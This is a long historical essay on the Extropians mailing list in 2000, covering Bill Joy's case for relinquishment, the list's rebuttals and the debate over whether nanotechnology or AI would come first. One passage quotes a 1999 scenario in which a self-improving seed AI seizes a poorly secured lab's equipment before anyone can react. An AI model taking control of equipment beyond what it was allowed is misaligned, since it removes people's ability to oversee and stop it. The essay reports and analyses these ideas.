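# The Extropians mailing list in 2000: Bill Joy, the Singularity Institute and the move to SL4

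## The Extropians list and its vocabulary at the start of 2000

The Extropians list was an email discussion list for people who wanted technology to extend human life, intelligence and freedom without fixed limits. The Extropy Institute, a small non-profit in California, had run it since 1991. Subscribers, many of whom called themselves Extropians, argued about ageing, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), molecular machines, artificial intelligence and whether people could do without governments. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy published a call to give up certain dangerous technologies, two people from the list helped to found the Singularity Institute to build a superhuman AI, and some of the discussion of AI moved to a smaller list called SL4.

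Max More, a philosopher and the institute's president, set out the creed in *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1996). It defined extropy as a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity and growth, which conveys the mood but could not be used to measure anything. His five principles were boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. The last was political. More held that free markets and voluntary dealings coordinate people better than any central authority, and he rejected coercion even for the common good. On technology he favoured "careful and cautious development" but promised that Extropians would "neither stifle evolutionary advancement nor cringe before the unfamiliar", a pair of commitments that Joy would challenge in his essay.

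David McFadzean, who managed the list, reposted the information file for new subscribers in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe* (1996). The file said that "many subscribers call themselves libertarians", and warned that anyone arguing for socialised medicine, or for dying a natural death at sixty, could expect refutation and then silence. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper *The Observer*, presented the Extropians as a Californian cult that wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. As late as February 2000, *Deep Anarchy List* (Mann, 2000) proposed a separate forum for "Deep Anarchy", More's term for a position questioning whether the state exists in the way its enemies suppose.

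The list was less closed by then than the 1996 file suggests. In *META: Extropians list to become two lists*, More (1998) announced a members-only list for people who already shared the basic values, and an open list where critics were welcome and the basics could be debated. The open list was to keep the old name and address.

Several subscribers matter for what follows. Natasha Vita-More was a futurist and designer. In *Our Extropian Future, with Natasha Vita-More*, the Lifeboat Foundation credits her as a co-founder of the movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to build a superhuman AI as soon as possible, and Brian Atkins joined him in founding the Singularity Institute. Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, wrote the summary of Extropianism in the new subscribers' file. Robin Hanson was an economist who was impatient with vague forecasts. Eugene Leitl expected the arrival of superhuman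 minds to be turbulent and possibly fatal for humans. Robert Bradbury designed imaginary computers on an astronomical scale. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) dismissed a computer the size of Jupiter because it would melt before it could use all of a star's power. Dan Fabulich and Samantha Atkins joined the year's arguments about AI.

Nobody vetted messages before they went out. In *META: List Principles, Guidelines and Procedures*, Greg Burch (1998), a lawyer and a director of Extropy Institute, announced that the institute could expel anyone at any time for insults or flame wars, though it would normally wait for a complaint that cited a particular message and would try to arrange an appeal. In *Re: Extropians Mailing List --Approval Procedure*, sent in November 2000, the institute's operations officer, E. Shaun Russell (2000), still described its lists as "free and unmoderated".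 By then, however, the institute had started asking newcomers for a telephone number and a fixed address after a run of personal attacks.

Yudkowsky (2000), replying under the same subject line, predicted that this would kill the list, which he valued mainly as "a de facto major rendezvous point for futurists". He wanted moderators to use the powers they had, and someone to check each newcomer's first five messages. Brian Atkins (2000), in the same thread, reminded him that the measure was temporary. The question came up again later that month over astrology and mysticism. More (2000), in *What is appropriate to the Extropians email list*, agreed with Yudkowsky that astrology had no place there but thought his idea of the list's scope "overly narrow". Yudkowsky was thus already asking for a stricter forum than the institute meant to run.

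### The surviving record

Traffic on the list was heavy, with 1,633 messages in the archive's index for August 2000, *Extropians*, or about 53 a day. Their subject lines cover gun laws, soy, copyright, cloning, a Burning Man camp and the National Nanotechnology Initiative, and include "No nanotech before AI". A volunteer has since built a searchable interface to the public archive and posted it on the web forum LessWrong. It first covered some 130,000 messages by about 2,000 authors over roughly eight years. The volunteer later added the successor list, bringing the total to about 256,000 messages.

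The list is much harder to study before July 1996, when the public archive begins. For part of that time it was private, and subscribers paid for it. In June 1999 a long-standing member, Harvey Newstrom, said that nobody had archived the early days. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, compared the loss, in capital letters, to the burning of the library of Alexandria. More (1999) told him the same day to relax, because "the list *is* archived". The early messages may therefore survive in private hands, but they are not in the public record. *Re: Nextropians: Where R They Now?* (1999), a message from a veteran of the list, warns against too much nostalgia, recalling that the list of the early 1990s already had "a bad infection of argumentative and poorly-informed subscribers".

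That writer's name is missing from the message's header, a common fault in the archive. Burch's rules of 1998 also have no sender in the header, and only the signature at the end identifies him. The dates are unreliable too. Messages in the August 2000 folder are dated from July 1996 to February 2036, presumably because the archiving software used the clock on each sender's computer. Anyone reconstructing a quick exchange has to check the order of messages against the passages each reply quotes.

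### Shared words

Members used several terms without explaining them. The *Singularity* was the point at which someone creates smarter-than-human intelligence and the future becomes hard to predict. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, whose 1993 essay the members took as their starting point, compared the likely change to the gap between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human. A chimpanzee cannot forecast the stock market, even badly. A *superintelligence*, which members often shortened to SI, is a mind far more capable than any human, one that would outdo the best physicists and the best negotiators at their own work. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was not a superintelligence because it was better than people at only one game.

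Yudkowsky coined the term *seed AI*, which *Re: seed AI* (Yudkowsky, 1999) defined as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Such a program might find a faster way to search its memory, install the improvement, and then use the time saved to look for the next one. Another subscriber, Rob Harris, immediately asked what "understand" meant and how one would make a program do it. This was a good question, because programs that modify their own code are easy to write, and nearly all the difficulty is in making them understand it. Yudkowsky referred him to a design document.

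*Nanotechnology* on the list meant building things atom by atom with molecular machines, as the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Engines of Creation*, a book on both More's and McFadzean's reading lists. Diamond, for instance, would be made by placing carbon atoms one at a time. The central device was the *assembler*, a proposed molecular machine that could build almost any structure. Given raw material and instructions, it could make a computer or another assembler. *Grey goo* was the feared outcome in which machines that copy themselves this way consume the living world. The fear rests on how fast they would multiply. If every machine copied itself once every thousand seconds, one machine would become more than 68 billion after 36 doublings, which would take ten hours.

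*Uploading* means copying a person's mind from the brain into a computer. McClellan's article opens in a Los Angeles flat, where a man who went by Jay Prime Positive describes the kind of body he would like to inhabit after uploading.

In August 1999 a newcomer asked what people meant by "surviving" the Singularity, and the replies used most of this vocabulary. Leitl told him that the times might become too interesting "for monkeys to survive", and that there would be great turmoil on the way. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Singularity?*, disagreed and offered a scenario that he presented as reassuring. It starts with a worldwide computer network, some freely available seed AI code, and a badly secured laboratory belonging to Zyvex, a company that was trying to build assemblers. The AI improves itself, takes over the laboratory's equipment, and everything is finished "before anyone has time to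 panic", though he added, "Or at least that's the idea."

### Shock levels

Yudkowsky also gave the list a way of sorting people by how much of this they could stand. His scale of future shock has five steps:

- Level 0 is the technology of everyday life, with which the average person is comfortable.
- Level 1 is the visible frontier, such as virtual reality or living to a hundred. Programmers and early adopters are at home here.
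- Level 2 takes in medical immortality, interplanetary exploration and major genetic engineering, the territory of the average science-fiction fan.
- Level 3 adds nanotechnology, human-equivalent AI, uploading and travel between galaxies. Yudkowsky placed the Extropians here.
- Level 4 is the Singularity itself, with superintelligence and the end of life as anyone knows it.

The scale was a guide to persuasion. Someone still uneasy about virtual reality might listen to a case for medical immortality, one level up, but talk of uploading would only frighten them. The Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, recommended the scale for this purpose in *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*. The institute asked readers which level they could face with "calm acceptance", and suggested that they had probably found the right one if the levels below seemed boring and those above seemed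 flaky.

People soon turned the scale into a measure of enthusiasm. In October 2000 a subscriber, Alex Bokov, suggested that New Age believers score as high on it as Extropians do and lack only the critical thinking. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?*, objected that the scale measured what no longer shocks a person, and put New Agers at about minus three, "since they can still be impressed by pyramids". He conceded that nearly everyone now used the levels for what fascinates people, and that he should probably revise the document. He used the scale loosely himself, placing galactic exploration at level 2 in the same message. His original meaning is more useful for judging an argument, since a person can be thrilled by the Singularity and unable to think about it calmly. SL4, the smaller list, took its name from the top level.

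### The argument over Vinge's Singularity

List members often used the same words to mean different things. In September 1998 Hanson tried to clarify the most important one, "singularity", by focusing the list's discussion on Vinge's own claims. He relayed Vinge's answers and later put fifteen of the posts on his website.

One dispute was over whether anyone could say anything about life after the Singularity. Finney (1998) used the popular comparison of humans with insects to argue that people might, after all, predict a few simple things about minds far above their own. A butterfly understands nothing about people, but it flees large animals, and this crude model works because some of the people who approach butterflies want to catch them. The comparison is less comforting than Finney made it, because a butterfly has no model of a plough, and people might likewise fail to foresee some dangers.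 It still defeats the claim that nothing can be known, which left room for Hanson's attempts to reason about such minds from competition and selection.

The sharper dispute was over how fast change would come. Vinge expected very rapid change once machines could run simulations faster than brains can. Hanson replied that progress had sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years with no change in the speed of human brains, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Finney suggested that computers would have to pass a threshold first, since they were still a small part of the world's total thinking power but would come to dominate it within a few decades. Hanson said that even then, an economy growing as fast as computer hardware would double about every two years, which might still be slower than Vinge had in mind.

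Hanson thought the nearest thing to a coherent argument for an explosion was one Yudkowsky had published on the web. Suppose researchers take two years to double the speed of computers, and the researchers are themselves computers. After the first doubling they think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to 4, so speed passes every finite limit within four years. Speed here grows at a rate proportional to its square and reaches infinity at a definite date, whereas in exponential growth the rate is proportional to speed itself and speed always stays finite. Damien Sullivan, another subscriber, accepted that each generation of chips helps engineers design the next, but saw no reason why the result should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

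Hanson disputed the link between thinking power and doubling time. He argued that the human population had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in hardware's doubling time, and that nobody would expect doubling the number of chip designers next year to halve it. This objection is strong against any version of the argument that measures thinking power by the number of people, but weaker against Yudkowsky's, in which the same researchers think faster. Extra engineers get in each other's way, which would not necessarily happen if the existing ones sped up. Yudkowsky did not defend the model on that ground. He called it an illustration of positive feedback and agreed that nothing justified extending the doublings forever. Hanson had asked for a growth law, but Yudkowsky instead expressed confidence in his own ability. He thought that with computing power equal to a human brain and a project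 on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could have a superhuman intelligence running within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

Others doubted that the Singularity lay ahead. Sullivan argued that companies are already superhuman intelligences, since no single person fully understands a Boeing 747. Michael Lorrey held that the Singularity is a horizon that recedes as people grow more capable. Vinge answered that "horizon" assumes the traveller stays the same person, and that the word doesn't fit a change as large as an embryo's growth into a child. When pressed for odds, he ranked a very abrupt takeoff from finely distributed computing as most likely, followed by no Singularity at all, because programmers would never master complexity. Hanson gave up ("O.K. Uncle") and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge just meant that big changes will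 come with superhumans.

Nobody in the fifteen posts asked how the builders of a superintelligence might make it treat humans well. The closest anyone came was a joke by Mitchell Porter, who said he had settled the open questions by flipping a coin. He reported that a superintelligence would not raise humans to its own level, but that whether it would leave them alone "remains uncertain".

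## Bill Joy's case for relinquishment and the Extropians' replies

Eighteen months after that exchange, *Wired* magazine ran a cover story on the dangers of the Extropians' favourite technologies. Bill Joy, who wrote it, was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. He had also written vi, a text editor used by at least two of the people who answered him on the list.

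Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, traced his unease to autumn 1998, when he heard the inventor Ray Kurzweil tell the philosopher John Searle in a hotel bar that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Joy had thought of such robots as science fiction. He had also set nanotechnology aside after physicists persuaded him that it might never work. Then, in summer 1999, the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that circuits made from single molecules were now practical. Joy had expected chips to stop improving around 2010, but he now thought they could keep improving until 2030. By then, he estimated, computers would be a million times as powerful as in 2000 (about twenty doublings, one every eighteen months), and someone could build an intelligent robot.

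### Joy's argument

Joy grouped genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because their products could copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered germ, an escaped assembler or a robot that builds robots can multiply, so one mistake can be repeated millions of times.

He then compared the new technologies with the weapons of the twentieth century. Nuclear bombs required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons usually required large facilities. The new technologies would require none of these, so small groups or even individuals could use them if they had the knowledge, which can be copied for almost nothing. Joy called the danger "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

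These premises support a stronger argument than most of his critics noticed. Suppose a million people can make a lethal plague, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing it in a given year. The chance that nobody does is 0.999999 to the power of a million, or about 37 per cent, so a release within the year is more likely than not, even though almost everyone is harmless. Laws may lower each person's chance, but the number of people who can make a plague grows as the knowledge spreads.

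Joy's argument depends on attack being easier than defence, which he mostly asserted rather than showed. It doesn't depend on conscious robots or on Kurzweil's dates. Drexler had proposed a shield of defensive nanomachines, a kind of immune system for the living world. Joy objected that it might attack what it protected, as immune systems sometimes do, and that shields against any of the three technologies would come too late.

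Joy used the atomic bomb as his example of how research gains momentum. Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues built the bomb because they feared Hitler would get one. When Germany surrendered, some of the physicists thought the work should stop, but Oppenheimer argued for continuing. Joy suspected that they continued mainly because the first test was so close. They went ahead with the test even though Edward Teller had once calculated that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the chance at three in a million. After the war, a plan for international control failed at the United Nations, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs. Joy expected commerce to make things worse this time, because companies were developing the new technologies for profit and nobody profits from publicising the dangers.

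Joy's case about intelligent machines was separate, because a plague requires a murderer or an accident, while the dangers described by the two writers who alarmed him about robots required neither. In a passage he found in Kurzweil's book, people let machines make more and more decisions because machines make better ones, until turning them off would amount to suicide. Joy learned only on the next page that the author was Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people. The roboticist Hans Moravec expected robot industries in a free market to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans could no longer afford to live. Finney (2000), in *Re: Responses to Joy in Wired*, complained that the three technologies had "very different properties in terms of their threats". He was right, since keeping pathogens away from murderers would not stop people from depending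 on machines or having to compete with them.

### What Joy proposed

Joy rejected escape into space because most people would stay behind and the danger might follow those who went. That left relinquishment, which he defined as holding back the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the unilateral American decision to abandon biological weapons. Treaties against biological weapons and chemical weapons followed in 1972 and 1993 respectively.

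Joy wanted inspections like those for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would get new protection for their intellectual property in return for opening their work to inspectors. Scientists would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it. Joy admitted that people would resist the loss of privacy, and that the nuclear problem of 1945 had been simpler because civil and military work were easier to tell apart.

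Joy did not say which research should stop. He thought golden rice, a crop engineered to contain vitamin A, was probably a good thing, and he looked forward to genetic treatments for most diseases. A ban on making deadly viruses would give up very little compared with a ban on robotics, and the essay contains support for either. His precedent was also weaker than he made it sound, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to develop them, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992.

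### The list's first reactions

M. E. Smith, who read the archives without subscribing, brought Joy's essay to the list on 13 March in *The Future Doesn't Need Us* (Smith, 2000). Smith had expected "vapid" cheerfulness from *Wired* but found a thoughtful article that was "quite anti-extropian". Smith also gave a political warning that once the issues became widely known, an overwhelming majority of people would share Joy's wish to prevent the end of humanity.

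That night Clark (2000), in *Luddites are everywhere!*, dismissed the essay as "pretty standard Luddite stuff" and was sad to find that attitude in Silicon Valley. Most of the next day's replies came under his subject line, and the mood was sour. Fehlinger (2000), in *Bill Joy*, had read only newspaper coverage but was irritated by a comparison of Joy to Einstein, who wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939 about the atomic bomb. Pruitt (2000), in *The future doesn't need us*, feared that "the statist crowd" would use the article as advertising.

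A few subscribers welcomed Joy's article. Ken Clements (2000) called it a watershed, because a respected engineer was telling the public that molecular nanotechnology was coming. Zero Powers (2000), who considered himself as keen on far-out technology as anyone on the list, shared Joy's concern and had little faith in Drexler's shields. Kurzweil put humanity's chance of survival at slightly better than even, and Powers did not want to flip that coin: "Heads you get immortality and unlimited wealth. Tails you get global sterilization."

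Bradbury (2000) answered him with odds of 80 to 90 per cent. He pointed to a draft Foresight Institute policy that would prohibit replicators capable of copying themselves in a natural environment. The rule would deal with accidents if everyone followed it. Bradbury argued that abundance would guard against deliberate attacks, because people whose needs are met have little reason to kill. That argument is hard to reconcile with Kaczynski, a mathematician who acted on a theory about technology. Joy had already remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski was not a molecular biologist. Bradbury worried most about "self-evolving AI's with no moral code".

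The most thorough early critique is missing its header, but Hanson's reply identifies the writer as Finney. Finney (2000), in *Re: Luddites are everywhere!*, called the essay a one-sided polemic and doubted each of its dangers. He thought it hard to design a grey goo that comparable technology couldn't defeat. He answered Moravec with the economic principle of comparative advantage, by which people and robots can both gain from trade even if the robots are better at everything. Suppose a robot can make 100 chips or 10 chairs in an hour, and a person only one chip or one chair. The robot gives up ten chips for every chair it makes, so it gains by buying chairs from the person at five chips each, and the person earns five chips in an hour instead of one. The principle guarantees that people have something to sell, but not that they earn enough to live on. It therefore doesn't rule out Moravec's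 scenario, in which humans die because the robots' demand has made land and energy too expensive for them.

Finney also accused Joy of looking only at the stakes and ignoring the odds, as people had with the millennium computer bug, which caused few problems. Joy had cited odds, including Kurzweil's and the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30 per cent. But he did not estimate how much relinquishment would lower that risk, and without such an estimate nobody could say whether it was worth what people would have to give up.

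### The Stanford symposium

On 1 April Joy argued his case at a free public symposium at Stanford University on whether "spiritual robots" would replace humanity by 2100. The author and cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter organized the symposium, and Leitl (2000) had advertised it to the list two days earlier. The Foresight Institute, in *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online*, called it the best academic debate on machine intelligence in years.

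In *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, Mike Linksvayer (2000) sent the list a long and irreverent account of the event. One of the two debates he heard was about how soon machine intelligence would arrive. Kurzweil and Moravec expected it soon, while two computer scientists, John Holland and John Koza, did not. Holland compared it with fusion power, which had absorbed billions of dollars over five decades because the theory wasn't good enough. Koza bred programs by selection and recombination, and found that matching roughly one second of brain activity took 10¹⁵ operations, or months on an ordinary PC. Kurzweil pointed out, and Linksvayer agreed, that a program has to learn something only once, because anyone can then copy it. Kurzweil did less well when he claimed that software was improving exponentially too. When Holland asked about this, Kurzweil could cite only better development tools.

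In the other debate, on relinquishment, Koza supported Joy against Moravec and the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle. By Linksvayer's account, Joy's case had narrowed to plagues that people could make in their basements. Joy argued that everyone was doomed if even a few of the world's millions of deranged people made one. Linksvayer believed that Joy put the chance of human extinction at 30 to 50 per cent. Joy was vague about remedies, though he mentioned arms-control treaties and strict corporate liability. In a note to his essay, he had cited an argument that under strict liability nobody should develop nanotechnology at all, because no company could ever cover the cost of destroying the biosphere.

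Merkle's answer was the "broadcast architecture", in which nanomachines carry no full set of instructions and depend on instructions from a transmitter, making a runaway machine much less likely. Linksvayer, who had not heard of the idea before, pointed out that anyone who found a security bug could broadcast bad instructions, and that a machine built to do one job a fixed number of times and then "die" would be simpler and safer. Neither design would stop an enemy who built machines without the safeguard. Linksvayer found both men annoying, Merkle extremely so, but judged Merkle "right" and Joy "wrong". He still thought many of Joy's concerns were valid, though he suspected Joy of courting fame.

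### More's reply, and whether Joy was uninformed

More (2000) had not read Joy's essay when the argument began. He told the list that he belonged to a private *Wired* email group with Joy and offered to pass on comments. His answer, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), appeared on Extropy Institute's website on 7 May, and he announced it to the list later that month in *Extropy Institute responds to Bill Joy*. He credited Joy with courage but called him ignorant of earlier work and described his policy as unworkable and "ethically appalling".

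Joy's essay shows that the charge of ignorance is mostly wrong. More wrote that, apart from attending a Foresight conference in 1989, Joy showed no sign of having read or heard the people who had worked on these problems. But Joy had spoken at that conference and had read *Engines of Creation* twice. He quoted the book's warning about replicators, described why Drexler founded the Foresight Institute and criticised Drexler's proposed shield. More also complained that Joy never discussed Kurzweil's scenario of people gradually merging with machines, but Joy did, and replied that the result might not be human. More also misreported the conversation that started Joy worrying, naming Moravec instead of Searle. He had better grounds for saying that Joy had ignored the Extropians, whom the essay never mentions, and newer safety proposals such as Merkle's.

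### Could anyone enforce a ban?

More argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies with such large medical, material and military benefits. He pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He thought a partial ban would be worse than none, because responsible people would give up the technologies and everyone else would keep them. He therefore wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and work on defences. More wrote as if Joy had assumed worldwide agreement, but Joy had described it as a condition for relinquishment and warned that an arms race would follow without it. Even so, More's argument is stronger on this point, because Joy did not explain how to reach agreement.

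More's alternative of going faster helps only if defences arrive before the attacks, and researchers who publish how to disable a pathogen may also teach others how to make one. He avoided this problem by setting genetic engineering aside as an "insignificant danger" compared with nanotechnology and AI, and so did not answer Joy's strongest example, the home-made plague.

Other critics thought that enforcement might succeed but would do terrible harm. Finney pointed out that Joy had said nothing about the dangers of universal monitoring. *Article critiquing Bill Joy*, which reached the list in June, predicted that a ban would need a global police state "even to fail plausibly". It gave the example of an 1875 British law against private experiments with explosives and rockets, after which German missiles fell on London rather than British missiles on Germany. A ban in one country does leave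 other countries free to continue the work, but Joy wanted an international ban.

Hanson asked why people were shocked to agree with Kaczynski about anything, since even an evil man can be right about the sunrise. Fabulich answered that the beliefs Kaczynski shared with Joy were the ones that had led him to kill. In a second message on 14 March, Finney went further, arguing that if humanity really faced destruction, a bombing campaign to prevent it could be justified, and that Kaczynski's fault was being ineffective. He meant this to discredit Joy, but the same inference would apply to anyone who believes in a serious risk of extinction, including several people on the list. It also fails as stated, because violence may do nothing to reduce a real danger. That autumn, Leitl called for force against AI projects.

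There was some middle ground between a total ban and a race. In a comment reproduced in *Responses to Joy in Wired*, Kurzweil said that he and Joy differed, if at all, on the "granularity" of relinquishment. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) thought the technologies inevitable and argued for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Max More also accepted "fine-grained" relinquishment among those willing to practise it, such as designing nanomachines that stop working without a rare ingredient.

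Brown and Duguid (2001), who wrote from outside the list, argued in *Don't Count Society Out* that both Joy and the optimists forecast from technology alone and so could not see how society might slow it. In 1974 experts predicted that the United States would have about 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about a hundred. Protest, regulation and wary customers checked genetically modified crops within a few years, without all of humanity having to agree. These examples weaken More's claim that nobody can hold back a profitable technology. They are less reassuring about a secret laboratory, because it doesn't depend on customers.

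Yudkowsky took a position between the camps. In *Re: Bill Joy again*, Yudkowsky (2001) wrote the following February that the threats Joy described were "more or less real", but that his remedies were unworkable and suggested a man in permanent future shock. Brian Atkins had already wondered, in a message that Finney quoted in June, whether accelerating the Singularity might be an alternative to relinquishment.

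### What would delay cost?

Extropians argued against delay because people were already dying. Bradbury guessed that hunger alone killed as many people as a full Boeing 747 crashing every hour, or about 3.5 million a year at 400 passengers per plane. Finney thought halting economic growth would kill far more people than Kaczynski had. Max More called ageing and death the "serial extinction" of humanity, and argued that anyone who held back the technologies that could end it was complicit.

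Some of this criticism attacks a policy that Joy never stated. Max More lamented the fate of people regaining their sight and hearing through implants, which Joy had not proposed to ban. But Joy had asked people to find outlets "beyond the culture of perpetual economic growth", so a critic could fairly ask what he would still allow.

Around 2000, some 50 million of the world's six billion people died each year. If a ban cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, it would save an expected 600 million of the people then alive, or roughly twelve years of deaths from every cause. Even if the banned technologies would have prevented every death, a delay shorter than twelve years would save more lives than it lost. Joy set no end date, so on this count More could win even against a fairly effective ban. If the count includes all the later generations that extinction would prevent, Joy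 wins easily. But More put the chance of a successful global ban at "practically zero", and a ban that prevents nothing does not justify even a short delay. His ethical objection therefore depends heavily on his practical one.

More also argued that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, it might not be the most ethical choice, because he found mere survival inadequate. Evidence about inspections or pathogens could not settle that disagreement.

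### Would replacement by machines be a loss?

A reply to Smith on 13 March, *Re: The Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), distinguished two meanings of the end of humanity. In one, grey goo or a plague destroys every mind like ours, which Extropians opposed as much as anyone. In the other, people change until they are no longer biological, which Extropians could accept but much of the public would regard as no better than extinction. Moravec went further, calling intelligent robots our "mind children" and arguing that it would be no more tragic for them to succeed us than for our biological children to do so. The reply blamed resistance to this idea on "mindless genetic programming". The archive has lost the writer's name, but Finney used the same argument in January 2001, which suggests but does not prove that he wrote the reply.

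The comparison with children hides the difference between being outlived and being killed. Parents expect to be outlived, but most would resist a child who tried to kill them. The word "children" also implies that the machines would inherit something their makers value. Joy denied this, writing that the robots "would in no sense be our children".

Hanson (2000) thought the essay was a sermon that would not persuade academics, and he took that passage to express Joy's key intuition. He compared Joy to a grumpy grandfather who disinherits his grandchildren for being different, and who forgets how little his own distant ancestors would have approved of him. The comparison works well against anyone who wants humanity to stay as it is. But Hanson was imagining descendants who become more robotic "incrementally and voluntarily", whereas the humans in the Moravec passage Joy quoted have no choice.

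Finney returned to the question several times. In an October message quoted by J. R. Molloy (2000) in *Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, he distinguished death by grey goo from replacement by an "expanding, curious, exploratory" superintelligence. In November, in *Re: Campus Debate*, Finney (2000) asked what Joy's title meant. The best reading he could find was that the future doesn't need us because our mind children can do the job, but he noted that Joy never makes this point. In *Re: more on Brand and the Singularity idea*, Finney (2001) held that it mattered little whether our descendants were "meat or metal". He was answering Fehlinger, who suspected that such calm about being replaced was part of what frightened people like Joy. Fehlinger replied that Moravec had darker ideas in his later book, where unenhanced humans protect themselves by requiring people who want to expand their minds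 past a certain limit to leave for space.

Moravec could be more brutal than his admirers on the list. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *The Extropian Creed*, quoted him as saying that people would be "left behind like the second stage of a rocket". Some subscribers found this repellent too. In October 2000 *Re: Pointless Re: Eugene's nuclear threat*, apparently by Leitl, described putting mind children above everything as "the usual Moravecian form of mental derangement".

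## Nanotechnology or AI first, and the founding of the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky took the dangers of nanotechnology at least as seriously as Joy did, but he wanted to hurry AI so that it arrived first, whereas Joy wanted relinquishment. Late in 1998 he told another subscriber, Billy Brown, that his reason was "primarily to beat the nanotechnologists". He expected grey goo within a few years of 2000. He thought it was useless to try to slow the research, because that would only leave it to Saddam Hussein instead of Zyvex.

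In January 1999 Yudkowsky told Brown that nanotechnology would be more destructive than nuclear weapons, that a country could develop it with less warning, and that it would give a greater advantage to whoever struck first. Deterrence would therefore fail, and a nuclear power that felt threatened might attack before its rival was ready. Drexler's shields might cope with a malfunctioning assembler, but Yudkowsky thought "military red goo", meaning replicators built as weapons, would beat them every time. He concluded that the only option left was "a quick kill via AI". He was only nineteen but said he would not ask for more time, "because Zyvex won't wait".

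Yudkowsky himself expected nanotechnology to arrive before AI. Clark (1999), in *The race between Nanotechnology and AI*, quoted him as expecting nanotechnology to become possible in 2015, transhuman AI in 2020 and uploading in 2040, if progress kept to its current rate. Yudkowsky (1999), in *The Plan to Singularity*, therefore aimed for a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005. These dates were his guess at the deadline, not the dates he thought most likely, since "to avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology".

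Clark didn't mind which came first, because he thought nanotechnology would soon make uploading possible, and an uploaded mind running a billion times faster would serve just as well as an AI. Leitl (1999), replying under the same subject line, thought uploading would be much harder than breeding an AI. One method of uploading would put between a million and a billion nanomachines inside a living skull, which would be hard for people but "trivial to an AI". Brown doubted the danger itself. He thought even a specialised assembler would have more parts than a space shuttle, so designers would advance in small steps and no group would get far ahead of the rest.

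### The skyscraper that robots don't build

On 11 July 2000, in *No nanotech before AI*, Fabulich (2000) turned a doubt like Brown's into an argument that nobody could win a race against AI. He started from a sceptical website where Lyle Burkhead asked whether anyone knew of a system that could take any object apart and record it layer by layer. Burkhead meant to show that such "disassemblers" were far off. Fabulich thought this was nonsense, because people take things apart without blueprints. But they have not automated the process, and he came to think this was the real difficulty.

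Drexler had pictured assemblers making a rocket engine from raw carbon. Fabulich argued that nobody should expect anything of the kind until ordinary robots could put up an ordinary building. Builders already have machines that can lift and place every part of a skyscraper, and computers control some of them, but nobody can hand robots the materials and blueprints and leave them to build it. Nor do robots build other robots. A universal assembler would be one more machine for moving parts, on a much smaller scale. It could put atoms where it was told to, but someone would still have to work out the instructions for a large object and deal with whatever went wrong.

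He considered the obvious reply that robots don't build towers because there is too little money in it, whereas a machine that could copy any object would attract enormous investment. But he wondered how investors would get their money back if the machine could also copy itself. Even with the money, he thought the problem might remain unsolved past the end of the century, with progress coming "unstoppably, but gradually", as in robotics, but that a transhuman AI could solve it. He advised arming the AI with nanotechnology and stepping back, or better, leaving by rocket and hoping that it was friendly.

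Fabulich then applied this to the ways Extropians hoped to escape death. They might maintain their bodies with nanomachines, upload themselves, or build an AI to work out how to do either. Some had feared every order in which these technologies might arrive. If nanotechnology came first, grey goo would kill everyone; if AI came before uploading, the AI would; and if uploading came before AI, the first person to upload would. Fabulich answered that uploading almost certainly requires disassemblers that can work on a brain, and that these require AI. He argued that anyone racing against AI would lose, because "you have to use AI to cross the finish line".

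If this is right, it also removes Yudkowsky's reason for haste, since nobody could make grey goo before AI arrived. Fabulich didn't draw this conclusion, and Yudkowsky didn't concede it.

### Prices, engineers and fighter jets

Yudkowsky replied on 12 July that nanotechnology might indeed come slowly. For anything more complicated than raw diamond, a team of engineers might at first have to guide the assembly by hand and watch for errors, then automate it later. He guessed that the first products would cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram, too expensive for anything but tiny computers, and that prices would then fall tenfold every year or so. Hanson pointed out that this gradual view was already popular among nanotechnology people at the National Science Foundation.

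The price decline Yudkowsky assumed was not very gradual. At a tenfold cut each year, a material that starts at $1 million a gram would take nine years to reach a dollar a kilogram, a billionth of its starting price. From $1,000 a gram it would take six. If prices instead halved every eighteen months, the pace Joy had assumed for computers, each tenfold cut would take about five years, and the whole fall from $1 million a gram would take about 45. The rate of decline therefore matters far more than the starting price, and Yudkowsky gave no reason for the rate he chose.

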